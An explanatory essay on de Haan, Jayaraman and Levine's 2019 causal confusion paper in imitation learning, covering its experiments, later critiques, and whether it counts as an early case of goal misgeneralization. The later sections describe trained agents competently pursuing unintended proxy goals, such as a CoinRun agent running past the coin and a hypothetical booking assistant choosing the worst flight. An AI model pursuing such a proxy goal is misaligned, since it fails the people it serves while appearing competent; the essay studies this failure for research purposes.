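# Pim de Haan's causal confusion paper as a precursor to goal misgeneralization

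## What the 2019 paper showed

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Causal confusion is a failure in which the system relies on something that accompanied the expert's actions in the recordings but did not cause them. The term comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, have since treated the paper as an early case of goal misgeneralization.

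Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained with correct feedback keeps its abilities in a new setting but competently pursues an unintended goal. This definition comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Langosco's team trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. Neither paper cites de Haan's 2019 paper, which did not present its result as an alignment problem. Others drew the link later, so the case for calling the 2019 paper a precursor rests on its findings.

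Most of the work dates from de Haan's time as a visiting scholar in Levine's robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, where de Haan wrote a master's thesis on causal imitation learning. All three authors listed Berkeley as their affiliation on a shorter version presented at a 2018 workshop. By the time the full paper appeared as an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2019, de Haan had moved to Qualcomm AI Research and the University of Amsterdam. The workshop version uses "causal confusion" throughout, while the 2019 paper mostly uses "causal misidentification" for the same thing.

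### Cloning a driver

The method under study is behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. Someone records what an expert observed and did at each moment, then uses supervised learning to train a policy (a function from observations to actions) to predict the expert's action from the observation. Training requires no reward function, and the policy does not have to act in the world during it.

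The weakness of cloning is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. The expert's actions produced the situations in the recordings, but once the policy takes over, its own actions produce the situations it has to handle. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy with error probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own, because one mistake may lead it somewhere the expert never went. They cite an example in which a predictor learns to give the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item, then has to use its own outputs instead. With an error rate of 2% and 1,000 steps, the formula for this example gives about 488 expected mistakes, compared with the 20 that the error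 rate alone would suggest.

DAgger, a remedy for distribution shift, lets the current policy act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. This requires an expert who stays available. Many people got good results from plain cloning without it, which led de Haan and colleagues to ask whether distribution shift was still a problem, a question they answered using the example of a driver.

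Two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input shows the windshield and the dashboard, while the second's has the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

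An example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, illustrates the mechanism. In a recording of 1,000 frames, the expert brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light shows the expert's action in the previous frame. A policy that copies the light fails to brake in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and brakes in the first frame after the stop, when the light is still on. It makes 20 errors in all, or 2% of frames. Its error rate would be the same on new recordings of the same expert, so a held-out test would not expose the problem. When the policy itself drives, the light starts off, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off. It therefore misses all ten stops. A policy that never braked, whatever its input, would drive identically but have a 20% error rate on the recordings.

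De Haan and colleagues stressed in the workshop version that this differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones from the same source. Here, the light predicts braking in any recording of the expert, including new ones. The labels are also correct, since each frame is paired with the action the expert took.

### Why the correlation breaks

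The formal account divides the observation at time t, written Xₜ, into n variables. Those that influence the expert's action Aₜ are its causes. The rest, such as the brake light, are nuisance variables, which may correlate with the action but do not influence it.

A nuisance variable can predict the expert's action because both depend on the previous observation and action, Zₜ = (Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁). If the expert braked a moment ago, the brake light is now on. The pedestrian who was in the road then is probably still there, so the expert is still braking. Zₜ is therefore a confounder, a common influence that makes the light and the current braking correlate although neither causes the other. When the learned policy drives, the previous action in Zₜ is the policy's own, so the light no longer tracks what a good driver would do, though the pedestrian's presence still does.

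Cloning estimates p(A | X), the probability of each expert action given that the observation happens to be X. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy robust to the shift must instead model p(A | do(X)), the probability of each expert action when someone sets the observation to X. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal theory, means deleting every arrow that points into X in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. This removes the correlation that past events create between the light and the brake. In the car, someone would switch the light on and off by hand and see that it had no effect on the expert's braking.

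De Haan and his coauthors also prove that a learner which answers all such questions correctly must have the right causal graph, meaning the right arrows from observed variables to the action. Once the arrows into X are removed, the action depends only on the variables with an arrow to it, so two models that agree on every answer must have the same arrows. The proof assumes that the learner's model is faithful, meaning its graph shows every conditional independence in the probabilities.

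De Haan and colleagues concluded that finding the causal graph requires intervention, not just recordings of the expert. They tested whether recordings were enough on MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, after adding the previous action to the observation. The added variable shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so strength of association did not distinguish it from them. The usual next test measures how much information each variable adds once the past is known. All three values fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that nothing the expert saw had caused its actions. The values were this low because the past already determines the present in a deterministic environment.

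A policy with the right causal graph can still drive badly. Even if it looks only at the pedestrian, it may meet one at a distance or speed that no recording covers, and the graph doesn't specify how to respond. The graph only prevents errors that come from relying on variables that didn't cause the expert's actions.

### The experiments

To produce the effect deliberately, the team added the previous action to the policy's input in five control tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an unlabeled extra number in the input. In the Atari games, it was a small digit drawn on the screen. The control policies received random noise in place of the extra number, or the unaltered screen. Experts trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations, and within each task both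 policies had the same architecture and the same data.

All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When run in the environment, the policies whose input left out the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those whose input included it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower validation loss but earned less reward, so choosing between the two by validation loss would have selected the worse policy.

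These comparisons are about as clean as such comparisons get, since the conditions differ by a single added variable. They measure reward, which shows how badly a policy did but reveals little about what it was doing instead. This matters for the precursor claim because whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the system does competently while failing.

The tasks are also contrived because the experimenters planted the nuisance variable themselves. For evidence from a more natural setting, they used results from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019). *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* describes driving policies trained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some of which received an overhead picture that included the car's own recent path. De Haan and colleagues reported the results for a picture that turns with the car; Wang and colleagues also tried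 one that keeps north at the top. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the expert on held-out data, so lower is better. Distance is the average distance driven between interventions by the game's own driver, and collisions are per 100 metres.

| Overhead picture | Car's past path | Perplexity | Distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | shown | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
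| Turns with the car | not shown | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| North at the top | shown | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
| North at the top | not shown | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |

In both versions, including the past path improved prediction but made the driving worse, even though the training data included recoveries from errors, which Wang's team had produced by adding noise to the expert's steering. De Haan and colleagues call the results strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings. That seems somewhat too strong, because the collision counts vary a great deal from run to run and nobody altered the displayed path to check that the policy relied on it. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, and the diagnosis remains open to dispute.

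Researchers at KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia ran a more direct test in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021). They trained cloned policies on ordinary Pong, with nothing added to the screen, and then masked the score. The policies played badly. Policies trained with the score masked played well whether or not it was visible. So a nuisance variable that is already part of the game can do the same harm as one that researchers add.

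Similarly, in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a two-armed robot learned to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other, but its performance dropped drastically after a mild change in its surroundings. This only partly resembles the brake light example, because the experimenters changed the robot's surroundings, whereas the confused driver causes the shift through its own actions.

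### The remedy and its limits

De Haan and colleagues proposed to find the true causes by trying different subsets of the input variables. An observation with n variables has 2ⁿ candidate subsets. Each can be written as a mask G, a string of n ones and zeros, where a one keeps a variable and a zero blanks it out.

Training a separate policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of variables would be infeasible, so de Haan et al. train one network to represent all of them. For each training example, they draw a mask uniformly at random and multiply the observation by it. The network receives the masked observation and the mask, and learns to predict the expert's action. After training, fixing the mask gives the policy that uses only the variables the mask keeps.

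The last step is to find the right mask, which the paper does in two ways. If an expert is available, the learner runs the mixture of policies, collects the situations it reaches, and picks out those where the action varies most from mask to mask. The expert labels these, and the learner scores each mask by how well its policy matches the labels. If there is no expert, the learner runs the policy for one mask through a whole episode and records the total reward, called the return.

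The 30 variables used for Pong allow over a billion masks, too many to score individually. The search therefore gives each variable a weight and models a mask's score as the sum of the weights of the variables it keeps. After each trial, it refits the weights by linear regression, and it tries promising-looking masks more often in later trials. At the end, it returns the most probable mask.

On MountainCar and Hopper, searching by returns recovered the correct mask and closed most of the gap to the unconfounded policy within tens of episodes. Expert queries also recovered the correct mask, closed part of the gap and beat DAgger, which needed hundreds of queries to do as well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. In all three Atari games, searching by returns improved the confounded policy, and in Pong and UpNDown the improved policy matched the unconfounded one. To see what the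 chosen mask had discarded in Pong, the team replaced the discarded variables with random values and redrew the screen. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, and the planted digit changed.

The method depends on the input being split into separate variables. If one variable mixes the pedestrian with the brake light, no mask can keep the first and drop the second. Images aren't split up this way, so for Atari the team first trained another network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each screen into a few dozen numbers that are meant to vary independently. That step alone lowered the reward somewhat. To test how much separation matters, they mixed the three MountainCar variables together with a fixed rotation. The final reward fell from −137 to −145 when they searched by returns, and from −140 to −165 when they used expert queries.

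Expert queries failed altogether on the Atari games. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" attributes this to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward. The paper also acknowledges that its remedy was validated only in synthetic settings with planted nuisance variables, not on the driving problems that motivated it.

The search is also necessary, because random masking alone did not cure the confusion. The KAIST and Microsoft group drew the previous action on the screen in 27 Atari games. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the mask-trained network had a median score of 36.2% when used without any interaction, compared with 44.1% for plain cloning.

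Searching by returns worked best but has the most awkward requirement, because someone has to measure the true return, even if only as a single number per episode. Imitation is attractive mainly where nobody has a usable reward to measure. Bad candidate policies also have to act before the search can reject them, which is dangerous in a car, though harmless in Pong. Later methods have tried to avoid interaction altogether. The KAIST and Microsoft group hid whole objects at random during training and reached a median of 51.2% on the same 27 games, and *GABRIL* (2025) describes how to steer a policy towards the causes using data on where people look.

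## Causal confusion compared with shortcut learning

An image classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. It then does well on new photographs of cows in fields but misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. Unlike overfitted rules, shortcuts pass the standard tests. Networks that rely on them can still generalise beyond those tests, but in directions nobody intended. For instance, networks confidently label certain abstract patterns as guitars.

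The brake-light driver fits this description because its rule predicts the expert's actions in new recordings but fails on the road. As with the cow classifier, several rules fit the training data, and training produced one that later fails.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. The result may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, and the team found that predictors differing only in such choices behaved differently under stress tests. They separate this from structural failures, in which the best predictor of the training data has to use a misleading cue. One example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged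 cancerous. The marks may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked, so a classifier that ignored them could have scored worse.

Causal confusion comes in both forms. A policy that watches the pedestrian predicts the driver's braking at least as well as one that copies the light, so a policy can fit the recordings without making the mistake. But in Pong and Grand Theft Auto V, the policy that performed worse when run scored better on held-out data, much as the classifier that used the ink would.

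### A cue that the policy itself produces

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the cow classifier and the cloned driver under a single definition. (Jayaraman, a co-author of the 2019 paper, is also a co-author of this one.) A shortcut θₛ has about the same average error as the intended solution θ* on the training distribution, but a far higher error on some other distribution:

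L_in(θₛ) ≈ L_in(θ*), while L_out(θₛ) ≫ L_out(θ*).

One remedy also helped with both. The team gave the network a rough first guess, computed from the part of the input most likely to matter, such as the foreground of a photograph or the latest camera frame.

The definition leaves out where the second distribution comes from. Photographs of cows on beaches exist regardless of what the classifier does, and it fails only when someone shows it one. A policy's second distribution consists of the situations the policy itself reaches, so changing θ changes both the policy's actions and the situations it encounters. Because of this agent-induced shift, deployment alone can break the correlation, even if the roads, weather and pedestrians stay the same. It also means that nobody can assemble one test set in advance that is right for every policy.

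Causal confusion can also make errors sustain themselves. When a car wrongly stays still, it adds another frame of standing still to its own history, which makes it more likely to stay still again, whereas a classifier that misses one cow is no more likely to miss the next.

The 2019 paper's telltale symptom of causal confusion, that more information leads to worse results, can also appear in shortcut learning. A cow classifier, for example, can improve when the background is cropped out. Unlike the classifier, a model that acts can't easily do without the harmful information. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, or a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van. Earlier frames do, but they also show what the driver was doing a moment ago.

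### Copycat policies

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) narrowed causal confusion to the case of copycat policies, which mostly repeat the previous action. They expected these policies to arise when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. For a driver waiting at a traffic light that turns green, repeating the previous action is correct at every moment except when the driver sets off, so a policy that only does this never sets off. They add that the experiments in de Haan's 2019 paper all belong to this narrower case, since each included the previous action in the input.

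Their own experiments used six simulated robot tasks, without adding a misleading cue to the inputs. They hid everything except the joint positions, so a policy needed at least two frames to work out how fast a joint was moving. To detect copying of earlier actions, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the network predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.00107 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable a clone's actions were relative to the expert's, the less reward it tended to earn.

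The remedy trains a second network, called an adversary, to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and penalises the policy when the prediction is correct. The adversary also receives the expert's current action, so the policy is not penalised for keeping information that the previous and current actions share. A further penalty discourages the policy from passing on more information than it needs. The table gives average reward over five training runs.

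| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

Adding history raised the average in five of the six tasks, although the gain in Hopper was well within the variation between runs. The extra information therefore did not make these policies worse overall, but they lost much of its benefit through copying. In Hopper, the adversary alone gave held-out prediction about ten times worse than plain cloning but more than twice the reward. The 2019 search method earned less reward than plain two-frame cloning on all four tasks where it could run, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of splitting the input into separate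 variables. Their own method did not significantly improve results with image inputs, a problem they left open.

### Is it a causal problem at all?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that the failures attributed to causal confusion occur, but reject that explanation. They blame covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not, and argue that feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs makes the shift worse.

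They argue that the previous situation and action, Zₜ, confound the brake light and the braking if one looks at those two alone, but that the network also sees the pedestrian and everything else that influenced the expert. Given the full observation, Zₜ has no further bearing on the expert's action, so p(A | X) equals p(A | do(X)) and no confounding remains. With unlimited recordings of every situation and a network able to represent the expert, plain cloning would recover the expert's policy. The failure must therefore come from too little data or an inadequate network. An imperfect policy will make some errors, and one that relies on the previous action makes errors that are rare in the recordings but serious on the road.

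They also reran cloning on standard control tasks with 25 expert demonstrations each. On MountainCar, the clone averaged −107.8 and the expert −99.6. Adding the previous action changed the clone's average only slightly, to −105.4. On Walker2d, adding it lowered the average from 5,349 to 4,451, though the scores behind the second average varied widely. These results are good evidence that the previous action doesn't necessarily ruin a clone, but they are weaker as a rebuttal of the 2019 experiments, because MountainCar is the only one of those five tasks for which the team published scores with the previous action included.

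Most of the 2019 paper's claim would still hold if the point about confounding were right, because a policy can misidentify the causes of an expert's actions without any hidden variable. p(A | X) is informative only for situations that occur in the recordings, which seldom include a good driver halfway through a stop with the brake light off. A policy's behavior in that situation depends on which inputs it learned to rely on. Covariate shift accounts for the change in the inputs, but only the causal description explains why the change hurt the policy that could see the dashboard and not the one that couldn't.

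The remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the problem is mistaken causes, the remedy is to find the nuisance variables and remove them. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, do this by varying the system's starting state, which requires neither expert queries nor rewards. If the problem is covariate shift, nobody has to identify the causes. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then giving the expert's examples of those situations more weight in training.

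The invented recording of 1,000 frames shows how this would work. Suppose the policy sees only whether a pedestrian is in the road and whether the light is on, and that a pedestrian is there in exactly the 200 frames that call for braking. The expert encounters a pedestrian with the light off in ten frames, one at the start of each stop. The light-copying policy never brakes, so it encounters that combination in all 200. Each of the ten frames therefore gets a weight of 20, which raises the copying policy's error on the recording from 2% to 20%, its true error on the road. Training would then favor a policy that responds to the pedestrian.

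Reweighting fails if the policy reaches situations the expert never visited, because there are no expert examples there to reweight. Adding the distance to the pedestrian to the input could be enough to cause this. In such cases, Spencer and colleagues accept that a learner whose network cannot represent the expert needs to query the expert further, as in DAgger. Their experiments also did not show that reweighting is better than cloning, because cloning already did so well on their benchmarks that there was little room for improvement.

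Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, agree that the 2019 examples contain no true confounder, but they think real recordings often do. (Two of them, Choudhury and Bagnell, had also worked on the covariate-shift paper.) For example, a pilot may try to fly a quadcopter straight in a steady wind that pushes it left and keeps turning it further left. In the recording, being on the left is then correlated with turning left. A clone may learn to turn left when it is on the left, and so swerve more than the pilot did. The recorded action is aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁, where π is the pilot's intended policy, sₜ the state and u the noise. The term uₜ₋₁ also affected the previous action, and through it the present state. Because it influences both the state and the action that the learner is trying to relate, more data of the same kind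 will not remove the error.

Their remedy comes from econometrics. The earlier state sₜ₋₁ influences sₜ but is independent of uₜ₋₁, so it can serve as an instrument, a source of variation unaffected by the noise. One version of the method clones the expert, uses the clone and a simulator to generate new samples of each next state, then learns to predict the recorded actions from those samples. Another version needs no simulator. Both did better than cloning on three simulated tasks and, with enough data, nearly matched the expert on two of them. A large gap between the method's output and the clone's is also a sign that a dataset contains such noise.

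The noise in these experiments was artificial, and the method assumes that noise is added to the intended action. The longer a disturbance lasts, the further back in time the instrument must come from, and the less information it provides about the present. Swamy and colleagues offer their account as a plausible explanation of why cloned drivers repeat their previous actions. It may be right for some of them, but it can't explain every failure, because the brake-light driver would fail even if every recorded action were exactly what the expert intended.

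### When the expert knows more

A hidden influence may also be something the expert can see. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers influences the expert can see and those it can't, and treats correlated noise as the special case in which the expert takes no account of it. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) study influences the expert can see in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. They consider drivers who slow down after hearing a forecast of ice, and a car that learns from them without hearing the forecast. In the recordings, driving fast is good evidence that there is no ice. When the car drives itself, its speed is no longer evidence about ice, but a cloned policy still responds to that speed as if an informed driver had chosen it.

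They illustrate this with five slot-machine arms. One special arm pays out three times in four, and the others pay out one time in four. The expert knows which arm is special and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator sees only past pulls and payouts. Suppose it pulls an arm at random and wins nothing. Cloning counts the pull itself as evidence, so it gives that arm a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the other four a weight of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The estimated probability that the arm is special rises from 20% to 33%, even though it paid nothing. Counting only the payout gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the probability falls to about 8%. A policy that counts only payouts gradually approaches the expert's behaviour, while the clone tends to repeat its first choice. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022)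 describes a similar problem in which the clone settles on a random arm for good and does no better than chance.

To learn the better policy, Vuorio and colleagues let the imitator explore, and they train a model to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. They use this model to fill in the hidden fact in the expert's recordings, then train a policy that takes that fact as an input. This method needs access to the environment but no expert queries or rewards. They also prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only with infinitely many recordings of infinite length in which every situation and action keeps recurring.

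The later paper describes the 2019 problem as one in which the learner observes the full state and has no hidden confounder to infer. De Haan and the critics now seem to agree on this point.

### Robots with longer memories

Recent work on robots still reports the failure, although less uniformly than the early papers would suggest. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that require memory, such as entering a password with repeated digits, where the robot has to keep track of how far it has got. Its diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, did not collapse when given a history, but they performed much worse than a policy that received the relevant facts directly.

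To find out why, the team trained a classifier on the policy's internal features to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed. The classifier's error was 7.2 times higher on the policy's own runs than on expert demonstrations when the policy predicted 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times higher when it predicted 50. The team then trained the visual part of the network to predict the number of presses, which is information the task requires. Accuracy improved on unseen expert demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

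Directing a network to the right variable may not cure causal confusion, because the network can estimate that variable from the wrong evidence. Mark and colleagues attribute this problem to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations contain few of them. They use a vision-language model to select a few important past frames, and in real-world tests this method achieved success rates 70% higher than the best alternative.

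In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They trained nearly 200 policies on five simulated tasks, with histories of up to 80 observations. A longer history never hurt performance in a simple lifting task. In two other tasks, it hurt performance when the policy had half the usual amount of training data, but the harm shrank as the data grew. One common network design often failed badly with long histories where another did well. On a real robot, 100 demonstrations were enough to train a policy with a history of 92 observations to do well at a task that required scooping marshmallows exactly twice.

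That pattern fits the covariate-shift diagnosis, which emphasises data and the choice of network. But Agarwal and colleagues measured success, not which inputs the policies relied on, and they say that whether causal confusion affects diffusion policies still needs rigorous study. Other researchers still design policies to avoid the risk. *Workspace Models* (2026) lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour as forms that shortcuts can take when a policy receives a long history, and *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) warns that a policy with unrestricted access to its history may learn spurious correlations between past observations and actions.

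The MIT results come from policies trained on one task each, so they do not show what happens in generalist policies trained on many tasks. The success of today's leading robot policies does not show this either. As Mark and colleagues note, most of them receive only the current observation or a short history, which removes much of the misleading information, as masking the dashboard did in the driving example.

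## Does causal confusion meet the definitions of goal misgeneralization?

The brake-light driver learned from correct labels and still fails on the road, both of which goal misgeneralization requires. The policy must also remain competent in the new setting, which is a harder condition to meet. A policy that simply breaks down there shows capability misgeneralization instead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason for separating the two. If a policy plans its actions with a model of how the world will respond, a more accurate model usually makes it fail less. But if the policy's estimate of reward is systematically biased, the same improvement can make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

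### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards. It occurs when a policy earns little of the intended reward in a new environment and, on average over the paths τ that it takes there,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if an agent produced it, meaning something that acts to obtain a reward. p_dev(τ) is its probability if a device produced it, meaning a fixed rule from inputs to actions. Since nobody knows in advance which reward or rule to consider, each is an average over many:

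p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R), and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The weight η expresses how plausible each reward function R or device d is before anyone sees the path. If reward is low and the device explanation is more probable than the agent explanation, the failure is one of capability.

The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), in which a triangle moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent here heads for one of the balloons, while a device chooses each move based on its last move and what is directly ahead. The agent explanation fitted better when the triangle took a direct route to the magenta balloon, but the device explanation fitted better by a factor of more than 200 million when it ran in circles for 25 steps. The device explanation also fitted better when the triangle followed the walls, although an onlooker might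 say that it wanted to avoid them. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the temperature near the setting" is about as simple a description as "start heating when it is too cold".

Langosco's team checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. Lower values of −log p mean a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
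| Goal in its training position, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula distinguished a wrong goal from a lost ability, but the team had scripted the paths to be clear cases of each, and none repeated a single action. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that useful weights for the possible goals are hard to choose. They therefore inferred their trained agents' goals from behaviour.

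### What the trained agents had learned

In CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end during training, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles after the coin had moved. To find out whether its goal was to move right or to reach the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agent's critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, had learned a different proxy from the policy. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

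Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training setup, agents that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

Adding a little variety to training isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze, varying the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. Ordinary training worked only once these levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. They also proved that a policy that pursues only the proxy can count as near-optimal if the share of these levels is no larger than the shortfall in score that training tolerates.

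The invented driving record has the same structure. The light and the right action disagree in 2% of frames, so a policy that copies the light is wrong in those frames. Training that stops within 2% of the best score may return that policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using a second algorithm to pick training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If an agent heads for the corner where the cheese usually lies, the algorithm picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In this maze task, every version they tried worked when such levels made up only 1% of the total, though some failed when they were rarer. The method needs a trustworthy reward, which cloning does not have. A cloned driver could instead learn from some cars with faulty brake lights, but someone would have to think of that in advance. Shah and colleagues see this need for foresight as the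 core difficulty with diverse training data.

An observer can also misread an agent's goal from its behaviour. Langosco's team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked its path to the gem. It had apparently learned to look for colour rather than shape.

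Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. In a batch of 100 that differed only in their random seeds, most agents had a strong preference for the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. Yellow on a screen mixes red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. Agents that used the green channel appear to have gone for the green line. On a plain black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained about half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

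So an apparent goal can depend on a cue as crude as a dashboard light. The maze agents differ from the confused driver in how they use the cue. A maze agent navigates to the object by whatever route the walls allow, while the driver only either presses a pedal or does not press it.

### A definition beyond reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training it from scratch. Tuning might mean a better prompt or a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the matching task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended goal but behaves consistently with a different one. The model need not represent a goal internally.

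*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah et al., 2022) uses three criteria to select its examples. The model must perform well in training but badly in deployment, it must have clear capabilities that it visibly retains in deployment, and its behaviour in deployment must be near-optimal for some non-trivial task.

One example is Monster Gridworld, in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn no points, but a shield and a monster destroy each other on contact. The team trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters soon after the first 25 steps. The agent trained on 25 steps then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on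 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

The closest parallel to a misled imitator is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, an expert partner often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The team then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past obstacles, incurred repeated penalties and scored far below a random policy, even though its input included its past rewards. When the team instead flipped the agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck, which the team classes as a capability failure.

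The partner's route resembles the brake light because it was correlated with the right choice in training but did not make that choice right. However, the experimenters broke this correlation by changing the partner, whereas the driver's own actions break the correlation with the brake light. Unlike repeating one's last action, following a moving partner through an obstacle course also takes skill.

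An example by Shah and colleagues shows how imitation can produce a wrong goal. An assistant looks for weights on price, stops and night flights that reproduce a customer's past bookings. The customer had paid extra to avoid stops, but someone who liked expensive flights might have done the same. The assistant settles on weights that favour expensive night flights and books the worst flight available. Unlike a behavioural clone, the assistant learns a reward from the past bookings and then chooses new flights to maximise it.

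### The 2019 policies against each condition

Neither team applied its definition to the policies in de Haan's paper. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from the published descriptions and results.

| Condition | Brake-light driver | Confounded Pong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Good in training, bad in use | Met | Met |
| Goal-seeking explains it better than a fixed rule | Not met if many goals are possible | Probably not met |
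| Keeps clear abilities | Depends on the rest of its driving | Unclear |
| Could be quickly tuned to the intended task | Untested | Suggestive evidence |
| Near-optimal at another non-trivial task | Arguable | Doubtful |

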